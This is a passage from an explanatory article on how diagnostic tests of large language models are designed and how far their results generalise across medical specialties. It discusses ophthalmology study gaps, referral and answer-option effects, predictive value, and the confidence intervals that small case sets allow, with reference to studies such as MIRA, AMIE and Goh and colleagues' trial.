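Privacy can indirectly affect the choice of diseases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 of the 187 studies (24%) clearly used real patient data, 94 used virtual patients or questions that did not describe a case, and the source was unclear in the remaining 48. Researchers who cannot easily use hospital records may turn to exam questions and teaching cases, many of which come from a single specialty. It may also be easier to get approval to use one department's records than a whole hospital's, although this is a guess.

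Restrictions on sharing images can exclude particular diseases. Only 19 of the 187 studies gave a model images, even though ophthalmologists rely heavily on images. The review attributes this to privacy concerns, problems with data sharing, and the lack, until 2023, of models that could interpret images well enough for clinical use. Text-only tests are easier to build for eye diseases that doctors can describe in words.

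### Journals and regulators

Doctors often write for journals in their own field, some of which are very specialised. A team that mixed eye, skin and kidney cases would have to publish elsewhere. Delsoz and colleagues published their corneal study in *Cornea*, and the related neuro-ophthalmology study appeared in the *Journal of Neuro-Ophthalmology*. A study of uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, appeared in *Ocular Immunology and Inflammation*.

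This evidence is only circumstantial, because a specialised study naturally ends up in a specialised journal whatever the reason for doing it. *Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2026) offers a limited check. Of the 87 studies it analyses, 65 (75%) appeared in journals in the top quarter of a citation-based ranking. Among studies of clinical decisions, 12 of the 15 on the retina appeared in those journals, as did seven of the eight that covered several parts of ophthalmology or the whole field.

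Narrow studies can therefore appear in highly ranked journals, but these figures do not suggest that broader eye studies do worse. They also cannot show how journals treat studies that cover several specialties, or which manuscripts editors rejected.

Regulation could also favour narrow tests. Regulators usually assess a medical device for a stated use, so a company selling software to detect one eye disease needs evidence about that disease and has little reason to test it on skin cancer. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*.

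Few published ophthalmology studies look like preparation for such an application. Of the 187 studies covered in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 165 tested existing models without modifying them, and only four tested a model in real clinical work. According to the review, device rules also do not clearly cover general-purpose models that their makers keep updating. Regulation may shape tests of commercial products, but it probably explains little about why academic researchers choose one specialty.

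### Gaps within ophthalmology

Most diseases may receive little attention even in a much-studied specialty. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* divides eye care into 12 subspecialties and puts studies with no single focus under "comprehensive ophthalmology". For each area, the table shows the number of studies of any task and the number of diagnostic accuracy measurements the reviewers could average. A study that tests several models can supply several measurements.

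| Area | Studies of any task | Measurements of diagnostic accuracy | Average accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive ophthalmology | 72 | 12 | 60% (50–69%) |
| Retina and vitreous | 32 | 3 | 48% (9–90%) |
| Glaucoma | 20 | 1 | 73% (41–91%) |
| External disease and cornea | 12 | 2 | 73% (43–91%) |
| Uveitis and ocular inflammation | 7 | 5 | 59% (47–70%) |
| Neuro-ophthalmology | 7 | 5 | 55% (37–72%) |
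| The other seven subspecialties | 2 to 11 each | 0 | None |

The reviewers averaged results only from tests with open-ended questions scored as right or wrong. Other diagnostic studies exist, but few figures are available. Retina has the most studies of any subspecialty, yet its confidence interval runs from 9% to 90%. The glaucoma figure is eight correct answers out of 11.

Seven ophthalmology subspecialties have no measurement, including children's eye disease, cataract, and the group that covers eye cancer. The review found only two studies of any kind in that last group. Someone who hears that researchers have studied language models extensively in ophthalmology could easily assume that this includes eye cancer, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

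Prevalence does not fully explain these gaps. Cataract is the world's leading cause of blindness, but only eight studies cover cataract and other lens problems. This may be because doctors can usually see a cataract when they examine the eye, so a written diagnostic puzzle about it would be of little interest.

Researchers' backgrounds may also influence which diseases they study. In *Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 15 of the 38 studies of clinical decisions concern the retina and one concerns children's eye disease. The paper speculates that retina specialists led earlier work on image-reading AI and then took up language models early.

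The averages also depend on which cases each team chose. GPT-3.5 averaged 65%, while the newer GPT-4 averaged 56%. The reviewers think this is probably because one study tested only GPT-4, on 422 unusually difficult cases. Combining narrow studies is therefore not equivalent to running one broad test, even within a single specialty.

### Giving up breadth for realism

Some teams limit the number of diseases so they can test more of a doctor's work. In most tests, the model receives all the relevant information at once. Hager and colleagues instead gave models a patient's account of the illness and let them request an examination, laboratory tests and scans, as a doctor would. Their test set has 2,400 emergency patients: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis.

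Hager and colleagues chose these four diseases because each is an important cause of abdominal pain, which accounts for about 10% of emergency visits, and because standard tests distinguish them well. The results of those tests were in the hospital's records. The researchers also say that preparing data for every step of the diagnosis made it impractical to include all abdominal diseases.

This took them a lot of preparation. They first searched for diagnosis codes, then read each discharge summary to check that the disease was the patient's main diagnosis. They removed patients whose notes revealed the diagnosis at the start, and those without a physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging. They also built a dictionary of test names so that the system could find the right result whatever name a model used. For each disease, they used clinical guidelines to decide which tests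 and treatments a model should request.

The three models that completed the full task scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower when they had to request information than when they received it all at once. One of them, OASST, diagnosed only 44.1% of pancreatitis cases, partly because it often failed to request the necessary tests. It requested pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of cases. An evaluation that supplied the enzyme results would have missed this problem.

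Recruiting doctors was a constraint even for a study with thousands of patients. Four hospital doctors diagnosed a subset of 80 patients, using all the information available. These are the 80 cases in Takita and colleagues' list. The models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors'.

In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment inside a copy of a hospital record system. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* describes it as a "co-pilot" for doctors. The test used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview models and 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, the database that Hager and colleagues used.

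In a comparison with ten physicians on 311 of the cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8% and the physicians' was 78.1%, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. MIRA requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the physicians requested 38.3%.

The cases cover eight diagnoses. Four are the abdominal diseases that Hager and colleagues used, and the others are pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), urinary tract infection and pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues say they chose seven of the eight to reflect common reasons for emergency visits, such as abdominal pain, cough, shortness of breath and fever. They added 23 patients with pancreatic cancer to test the system on a rarer, more serious disease.

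In the published peer review, one reviewer objected that the eight diagnoses left out patients with several diseases or vague symptoms. Ferber and colleagues replied that the patients kept all their other illnesses and medicines, that many had arrived with vague complaints, and that neither MIRA nor the physicians saw a list of possible diagnoses. This answers part of the objection, since the test does include complicated patients, but the test cannot show how MIRA would diagnose diseases other than these eight.

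The selection may also have made the cases easier. Ferber and colleagues chose patients by both their first emergency diagnosis and their final hospital diagnosis. They excluded people admitted with a completely different working diagnosis, because the evidence for the final one might have appeared only later. This was fair to MIRA and the physicians, who saw only early information, but it also removed many patients whom the original doctors had first misdiagnosed, for whom a second opinion could be especially valuable.

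Reviewers also criticised the original comparison group of four residents and two specialists. Ferber and colleagues recruited four board-certified physicians and repeated the comparison. When a reviewer suggested testing several thousand more cases with automated grading, they declined, saying their test set was already larger than those in related studies. The revised study had a stronger comparison with doctors but covered the same eight diagnoses. A lack of physicians cannot fully explain why the diagnoses stayed the same, because the reviewer's proposal would not have required more physicians.

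The need for a clear standard can narrow a test further. MIMIC-IV lacks detailed notes on patients whom emergency doctors sent home, so Ferber and colleagues added 80 constructed cases to test whether MIRA could decide who needed admission. They used only pneumonia and pulmonary embolism because doctors have established scores for judging whether patients with these diseases can safely go home. For diseases without such a score, the researchers would have had to rely more on individual doctors' opinions. MIRA missed none of the patients who needed admission.

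### When a narrow study is the right choice

A narrow study can have a more reliable reference diagnosis than a broad one. Ferber and colleagues had physicians check each record against the minimum evidence that medical guidelines require for its diagnosis. Of 600 records, they rejected 26 because information was missing, such as a chest X-ray from another hospital. Another physician later reviewed 90 of the remaining cases using only the early information and agreed with every diagnosis. A team studying 200 diseases would need a separate set of criteria for each one to do the same.

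Concentrating on a few diseases also gives more precise results for each. The smallest group in the study by Hager and colleagues has 257 patients with diverticulitis, enough to measure a model's accuracy on that disease to within about six percentage points. If the same 2,400 patients were spread evenly over 240 diseases, each disease would have ten, and the margin of error could be around 30 points. Larger groups also make it easier to find out why a model fails. One model, Meditron, missed most cholecystitis cases because it answered "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation, a pattern that could have looked like chance with only two or three such patients.

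Expert grading is also easier to arrange for a single specialty. In the study by Zandi and colleagues, three ophthalmologists graded the whole set of eye complaints, and a panel like this can apply similar standards throughout. In a broad test, a difference in scores between two specialties may partly reflect stricter grading in one of them.

The strongest reason to study a single disease or specialty is that the model will be used only there. An eye clinic that wants help deciding how quickly to see people who phone with eye problems has little need for a test on kidney disease. Lyons and colleagues and Zandi and colleagues both examined this kind of decision. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, GPT-4 judged urgency correctly in 43 of 44 cases, and the trainees did so in 38. In the study by Zandi and colleagues, the two chatbots gave appropriate advice on urgency in 90% of cases, although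 their leading diagnosis was right in only 49%. For this clinic, accuracy on urgency matters more than diagnostic accuracy or accuracy in any other specialty.

But a narrow use can still involve many diseases. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that a model working on its own would have to perform well on every disease that could cause the patient's complaint. All their patients had one of four diseases, so a model would have lost no points for never considering kidney stones, even though it could then miss every emergency department patient who had them.

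Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting patients based on their complaint instead of their final diagnosis. To cover cases like the man with back pain from the first section, a study should include everyone who comes to a particular clinic with back pain, whether the cause turns out to be a strained muscle, a fracture, cancer or tuberculosis. The study would still be narrow, and tuberculosis might account for very few of its cases. But it would test the model on the decision the man's doctor faced, because nobody knew he had tuberculosis when he arrived.

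## What a result in one specialty says about the others

If a language model correctly diagnoses 85% of the cases in a test from an eye clinic, it may not do as well with a kidney specialist's or a family doctor's patients. The eye patients had already seen someone who sent them to the right clinic, the model may have chosen from a list of eye diseases, and some of those diseases may be far rarer elsewhere. Any one of these can make the 85% misleading in another setting, and readers can usually check for them in the published paper.

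### Patients who have already been referred

Most patients reach an eye clinic because a doctor or optician thinks the problem is in the eye, so a model tested on those patients can ignore most diagnoses. The case description often makes it obvious that the problem is in the eye, for instance by giving the pressure inside the eye or a specialist's view of the retina.

Finding the right specialty is a large part of diagnosis. *MeDxAgent* (2026) tested a system of AI agents that consult one another on cases from 20 specialties. The system's diagnosis belonged to the correct specialty in 70.4% of cases. Ophthalmology had the highest figure, at 86.8%, followed by obstetrics and gynaecology, neurology and dermatology, at 83% to 84%. In most errors, the system chose a disease from a neighbouring field. In some, it named a disease of one organ when the patient had a disorder of the whole body. This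 can happen with eye patients too, because inflammation inside the eye sometimes comes from tuberculosis or an autoimmune disease.

Suppose a model finds the right specialty for 70% of patients who have not yet seen a specialist, and names the right disease for 80% of that group. Its accuracy across all the patients is 56%. If a doctor chooses the right specialty first, and the model does equally well with the patients it would have assigned to the wrong one, its accuracy rises to 80%.

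Referral can also make a test harder, because family doctors treat many simple problems themselves and refer the patients who puzzle them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and it warns that its findings may not apply to straightforward primary care visits. An eye-clinic score could therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do in a family practice. A test that describes patients as they were at their first visit, before anyone had chosen a specialty, would be a better guide.

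### Lists that contain the answer

Comparisons by Fang and colleagues and by Nananukul and Kejriwal showed that answer options raise most models' scores. Some models gain more than others, so a test that provides options can hide large differences between models.

*DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,113 difficult published cases, with and without four answer options. OpenAI's o1 named the right diagnosis in 31.1% of cases without options and chose it in 61.9% with them. Baichuan-M1, a small medical model, went from under 10% to 58.3%. Adding options cut o1's lead to less than four percentage points, though it had been more than three times as accurate without them. Both models are now old, but the pattern matters for anyone reading a closed-list result.

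The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. One question from Zhu and colleagues describes a man with an ulcer on his penis. Three options name a leukaemia or lymphoma and don't mention the ulcer. The fourth, correct option names a change from one blood cancer to another "presenting as penile ulcer", so a model could choose it by matching words.

Naming a disease and choosing reliably between similar diseases also appear to be different skills. *CaseScope* (2026) tested models on pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Among the openly available models, those trained for pathology reasoning were the best at naming a diagnosis without options, but they were no more consistent than general models when given options to choose from. None of the 28 open models gave the same diagnosis across all ten rotations of the options in more than 21.8% of cases.

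A model that can only choose from one specialty's list of diseases will also misdiagnose clinic patients whose diseases are not on the list. If 30% of a clinic's patients have unlisted diseases and the model is right for 90% of the others, its overall accuracy is 63%. Its published score would still be 90% if the researchers had tested it only on patients with listed diseases.

### Case mix and the meaning of a positive answer

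Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). In a specialist clinic, 20% of patients have the disease, but in a family practice 1% do. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 patients in each setting.

| | Specialist clinic | Family practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct positive answers | 180 | 9 |
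| Patients without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| False positive answers | 80 | 99 |
| All positive answers | 260 | 108 |
| Share of positive answers that are right | 69% | 8% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. In the specialist clinic, a positive answer is right about two times in three. In the family practice it is wrong 11 times out of 12, because so many more patients there do not have the disease. The general formula is:

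positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.6% for a positive answer to be as trustworthy in the family practice as in the clinic. Negative answers are reliable in both places, with about 97% correct in the clinic and 99.9% in the practice.

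Overall accuracy does not show this, because it is 90% in both places. A program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate in the family practice but would miss every patient with the disease.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but Bossuyt and colleagues warn that they can vary with the setting. For example, patients without the disease may have different conditions in the two places, and some conditions are easier to mistake for the disease than others.

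A reader who knows the prevalence in their own clinic can put it into the formula if the study reports both sensitivity and specificity, but many studies of language models report only the share of cases diagnosed correctly. For an open-list test, a reader could work out the specificity for glaucoma by counting how often the model named glaucoma in patients who had something else. But if all those patients had other eye diseases, the count would not show how often the model wrongly suggests glaucoma in patients with migraine.

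### What the pooled studies show

Takita and colleagues compared models' accuracy in each specialty with their accuracy in general medicine, adjusting for differences between studies such as the type of task and the risk of bias. Accuracy differed significantly only in urology and dermatology, and they concluded that generative AI has "a wide range of capabilities".

This does not show that models perform equally well in the other specialties. Nine specialties, including urology, had only one study each, and these studies had between 16 and 306 cases. The gastroenterology and endocrinology studies had 20 cases each. If a model's true accuracy were 70% in endocrinology and 50% in general medicine, a test of 20 endocrinology cases would find a significant difference only about 42% of the time, even if researchers knew the 50% exactly.

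A single study also cannot separate the effect of the specialty from the effect of the diseases the researchers chose. Judging by their titles, the gastroenterology study concerns acute ulcerative colitis, the cardiology study one kind of angina, and the plastic surgery study complications of face and neck lifts. A result for ulcerative colitis is weak evidence about the rest of gastroenterology. The factors Takita and colleagues analyzed explained only 45.2% of the variation between studies.

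The two significant differences are also hard to interpret. Takita and colleagues warn that the urology result depends on one large study, which tested only GPT-3.5. They suggest that models did better in dermatology because it is a visual specialty and AI is good at recognising patterns. However, two of the four dermatology studies tested only GPT-3.5, which cannot read images. A more likely explanation for those studies is that written descriptions of rashes may have helped the model.

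### Recent scores by specialty

A test that covers many specialties allows a fairer comparison between them, because the models and the grading method stay the same. The tasks differ widely across four recent examples. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), seven models had to take a patient's history in conversation before making a diagnosis. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used questions from the Spanish exam for doctors entering specialist training. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sample questions from the US medical licensing exam and tested its models in early 2025. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) graded models' advice on 2,756 cases from online medical communities.

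| Test | Specialties with a score | Cases or questions in each | Where models did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hx2Dx* | 16 | 10 or more | Pulmonology (55 cases): 26.9% on average |
| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | 18 | 10 to 119 | Radiology and nuclear medicine: 47–68% for three of the four models |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | 10 | 8 to 27 | Infectious disease (12) and psychiatry (15): 60–70% for OpenAI's models |
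| Yan and colleagues | 38 | Up to 375 | Fields such as dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy |

Many of these scores are too imprecise to rank the specialties. In a group of 12 questions, one answer changes the score by about eight percentage points. A model that got 15 of the 55 pulmonology cases right would score 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 40%.

Pulmonology was the only specialty in *Hx2Dx* in which six of the seven models scored below 35%, even though partly correct answers counted. This agreement between models makes chance errors by one model a less likely explanation. But all seven models were tested on the same 55 cases, so an unusually difficult selection would have lowered all their scores. Only a new set of lung cases could show whether the models have difficulty with pulmonology itself.

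Results for dermatology vary widely between sources. In the review by Takita and colleagues, it was one of two specialties that stood out, with models doing better there than in general medicine. In *Hx2Dx*, two models diagnosed only one of 17 dermatology cases and a third diagnosed none. However, one correct answer out of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 27%, and the three weakest models in the test scored below 20% in most specialties. These results probably reflect the models and the way the cases were presented more than any fixed difficulty in diagnosing skin disease.

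*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives better evidence of a real gap between specialties. The average diagnostic score was 0.949 for neurology (confidence interval 0.880 to 1.018) and 0.646 for radiology (0.613 to 0.680). These intervals are far apart, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval for internal medicine, which scored 0.665, is too wide (0.490 to 0.851) to show whether models did worse there than in dermatology, at 0.761.

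Radiology also had the lowest scores for most models in the Spanish exam. Two tests are limited evidence, but they make a real weakness more plausible. Models may do worse in radiology because it depends heavily on images. If so, a good result on written cases would be a poor guide to a model's performance in radiology.

### The case for one general ability

Some evidence supports the view that a test in one specialty can indicate how well a model will do in others. Doctors in every specialty have to understand a patient's history, recall medical facts and weigh competing explanations. If one general ability determines how well a model does all of this, a model that does well on eye disease should also do well on kidney disease.

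Researchers have looked for such an ability with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied a related method to 19 models and five benchmarks, and one component explained 90% of the variation.

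But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate but related abilities, including comprehension and reasoning. Two medical specialties are presumably more alike than coding and general knowledge, so results from medical tests are more relevant here.

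Yan and colleagues compared the scores of 38 models across specialties. Correlations were above 0.9 among cardiology, infectious disease, haematology, and pulmonary and critical care medicine, so a model that did well in one of these nearly always did well in the others. Correlations were lower for pathology and radiation oncology, and Yan and colleagues conclude that general diagnostic skill does not automatically carry over to such fields. The lower correlations may partly reflect small samples, because scores from few cases contain more random error. The three largest specialties account for 790 of the 2,756 cases, which leaves an average of 56 for each of the other 35. The scores measure the quality of advice in general, including treatment, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

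In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 100 exam questions in each of 11 medical topics. They ranked the models by an ability score that accounts for each question's difficulty, then compared the ranking with independent evaluations, including expert preferences, safety tests and open-ended medical questions. In the six comparisons with the clearest correlations, the two rankings put roughly 74% to 87% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The ranking showed no such agreement with a test of summarising clinical notes.

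The same study found large differences between topics. GPT-5 ranked first overall but led in only eight of the 11 topics. Kimi K2, which ranked 12th overall, was well ahead of GPT-5 in communication skills but did poorly on lung and kidney questions. The communication result is less certain than the others because Luo and colleagues kept only 31 of the 100 communication questions after checking whether they measured the same ability.

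Training on medical text does not seem to give a model a clear advantage in a particular set of specialties. In the Spanish exam, Google's MedGemma-27B was less accurate than the general model Gemma-3-27B in 13 of 18 specialties and more accurate in only three, by at most seven percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that general ability matters more than specialised knowledge, although many of the differences amount to only a few questions.

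Each model also has many failures of its own, which suggests that general ability is not all that matters. Yan and colleagues compared the 100 lowest-scoring cases of several leading models and found limited overlap. Judging by their figure, two models typically shared about 39 of the 100. That is well above the four or so expected by chance, so some cases are evidently hard for most models.

### Ranking models and predicting accuracy

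A strong correlation between scores in two specialties means that models rank in roughly the same order in both, but their accuracy can still differ greatly. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in cardiology and 10%, 30% and 50% in pathology, the correlation is perfect, yet every model is 30 percentage points worse in pathology.

Accuracy also varies between medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve models they tested scored lower on MedBullets, a set of clinical questions, than on MedQA, which uses licensing exam questions. The drop ranged from 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points and was larger on average for the smaller models. The strongest model matched human experts on MedQA but not on MedMCQA, another exam benchmark. If accuracy changes this much between similar tests, it could change at least as much between an eye clinic and a kidney clinic.

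High correlations also depend on comparing very different models. In the test by Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%. With a gap that large, the stronger model is likely to score higher in almost any specialty. Buyers more often choose between a few leading models with similar scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal could separate groups of models but could not reliably rank those in the leading group.

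A test in one specialty is more useful for choosing between models in another specialty than for predicting their accuracy there. If one model beats another by 30 percentage points on several hundred eye cases without answer options, it will probably also do better on kidney disease. A three-point lead is only weak evidence of that. Whatever the lead, the eye test doesn't show how many kidney patients a model would diagnose correctly, so a kidney specialist who needs that figure would have to test the model on kidney patients.

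## How small test sets limit coverage across specialties

If a test has 60 cases, the median in Takita and colleagues' review, and spreads them evenly over ten specialties, only six will be kidney patients. That may be too few to show a kidney specialist how well a model diagnoses kidney disease.

### How precise a score is

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 52% of 60 cases. Another 60 patients from the same clinic would probably produce a different score, simply because they are different people. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. The simplest version is the score plus or minus a margin of error:

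margin of error = 1.96 × √[score × (1 − score) ÷ number of cases]

If a model correctly diagnoses 52% of 60 cases from one clinic, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so its true accuracy in that clinic is probably between 39% and 65%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or 240.

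The simple formula fails for very small groups and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model got ten out of ten cases right, its margin of error would be zero, as if it could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval is more reliable. If p is the score, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the formula is:

Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A score of ten out of ten gives an interval of 72% to 100%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more cases, for a model that scores 70% at every test set size.

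| Correct answers | 95% confidence interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| 21 of 30 | 52–83% |
| 42 of 60 | 57–80% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% |
| 350 of 500 | 66–74% |

Researchers often report a separate score for each specialty in a mixed test, but these scores can mislead when each specialty has few cases. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in all ten specialties, and the test has ten cases from each. The model will most likely score 90% in its best specialty and 50% in its worst. A reader could easily mistake this chance variation for a real difference in ability.

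These intervals account only for chance in the selection of patients for the test. If researchers chose unusually interesting cases, or if some reference diagnoses are wrong, the model's accuracy in a clinic could be well outside the interval.

### Diseases with no observed misses

Suppose a test set includes ten patients with a pulmonary embolism and the model identifies all ten. If the model misses a share m of such patients in general, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^10, which is 5% when m is 26%. A perfect result on ten patients is therefore compatible with a model that misses one embolism in four.

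The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a model misses none of n patients with a disease, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. The rule is accurate for more than about 30 patients, but for ten patients it gives 30%, which is slightly too high. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of embolisms, researchers would need about 300 patients with an embolism and no misses.

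If a test set includes only one patient with a disease, a correct diagnosis is still compatible with the model missing up to 95% of patients with that disease. When a test set has one case of each disease, this applies to every disease in it.

### Diseases that never appear

A small test set will also leave out many diseases altogether. If a disease accounts for a share p of a clinic's patients, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen patients has it is:

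chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of patients with the disease | 60 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

If one in 1,000 patients with back pain at a clinic has tuberculosis of the spine, a random sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including anyone with the disease, like the man in the first section. A sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one such patient, but only three on average. Even if the model identified all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%.

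A test set that omits some diseases can still give an accurate overall score. Suppose 200 diseases each affect one in 1,000 of a clinic's patients and together account for 20% of them. A random sample of 100 patients would include about 20 with these diseases, which gives the group its proper weight in the score. But those 20 would have about 19 different diseases, and the other 181 would be absent. The score could be a fair estimate for the clinic as a whole even if the model always missed one of the 181.

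Researchers often don't know how common each disease is. They can still estimate how much is missing with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate needs only the test set itself:

share of patients whose disease is missing from the test set ≈ number of diseases that appear exactly once ÷ number of cases

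Suppose 100 consecutive patients at a clinic have 47 different diseases. Eight common diseases account for 52 patients, nine diseases appear twice each, and 30 appear once. If we removed one of these patients at random, there would be a 30% chance (30 ÷ 100) that none of the others had the same disease. We can therefore estimate that about 30% of the clinic's future patients will have a disease that is not among the 47, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 42%.

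The estimate is much lower if researchers count ICD-10-CM chapters instead of full codes, because very few patients are the only one in their chapter. The method also requires random or consecutive patients. If researchers deliberately collect one case of each of 300 skin diseases, the formula gives 100%, which is meaningless for any real clinic.

### What small studies can show overall

Small studies can still answer some questions well. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) tested GPT-4 on 70 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first suggestion was right in 27 cases (39%), and its list, which averaged nine diagnoses, included the right one in 45 (64%).

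The 95% intervals are 28% to 50% for GPT-4's first suggestion and 53% to 74% for its list. They are narrow enough to show that GPT-4 could solve many puzzles of this kind, but too wide to rank it against older diagnostic software, which found the right diagnosis in 58% to 68% of cases from the same series in a 2022 study.

The intervals don't include uncertainty about the grading. Kanjee and colleagues rated each list on a five-level scale, and the two main graders gave the same rating in only 46 of the 70 cases. The results also apply only to unusual patients. One had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals, and GPT-4 suggested more common skin infections instead. That single mistake doesn't show how often GPT-4 would miss this or any other infection.

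*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 159 scenarios to compare 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text chat before suggesting diagnoses. Actors played the patients, and the doctors also questioned them by text chat. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the first diagnosis was right in 78% of AMIE's consultations and 66% of the doctors'. AMIE's lead was statistically significant whether graders counted only the first diagnosis or up to ten.

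The test set used by Tu and colleagues was large enough to show that AMIE was more accurate across these scenarios, but it included only ten scenarios with no worrying new diagnosis, such as constipation that had already cleared up. AMIE appeared to do better on those too, but ten were too few to rule out chance. This is a serious gap for a system meant for primary care, where doctors spend much of their time ruling diseases out.

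A similar lead is harder to confirm with half as many cases. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, they wanted to see whether it could handle real, disorganised records from a Boston hospital, and compared it with two experienced physicians at three points between triage and admission. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or a close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians.

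Those percentages correspond to 51 of the 76 cases for the model and 42 for the physicians. Both diagnosed the same patients, so the strength of the evidence depends on the cases that only the model or only the physicians got right. If they had diagnosed different patients, the 95% interval for the difference would run from the model being 4 points behind to 27 points ahead.

Suppose only the model was right in 12 cases and only the physician was right in three. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 20 and 11 cases, the model would still lead by nine, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Readers therefore need these counts as well as the two accuracy percentages.

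A test set of 76 patients is too small to assess the model on particular diseases. A random sample of that size has a 7% chance of including anyone with a disease that affects one emergency patient in 1,000. The results may not apply to longer hospital stays either. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the model would probably have done worse on the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

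### More answers from the same patients

Counting answers instead of patients can make a study look larger than it is. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) collected 244 completed answers from 50 physicians, all about the same six patients.

The trial by Goh and colleagues tested whether giving half the physicians access to GPT-4 improved their reasoning. Graders scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. Goh and colleagues had calculated that 200 to 250 answers would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference. They found a difference of two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The study was therefore large enough to show that a big benefit is unlikely, at least for similar physicians working on these six cases.

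GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval for this difference was much wider, from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues ran the model only three times on each case.

Recruiting more physicians would show more precisely how physicians perform on the six cases, but not how they would perform on other cases. Suppose the model's lead over physicians varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with thousands of physicians, the average lead across the six cases would then be uncertain by about 21 points either way as an estimate of the average lead on other cases.

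Goh and colleagues used six cases because participants in a pilot could complete no more in an hour. The researchers chose the six from 105 available cases to cover a broad range of problems, but excluded extremely rare diseases. Six final diagnoses can fall in at most six of the 22 ICD-10-CM chapters. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that no set of written cases can cover all of medicine, and say they meant theirs to assess general reasoning.

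Testing more models, like adding more physicians, does not increase the number of cases. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. This gives 609 combinations of model and case, but the results still depend on the same 29 cases.

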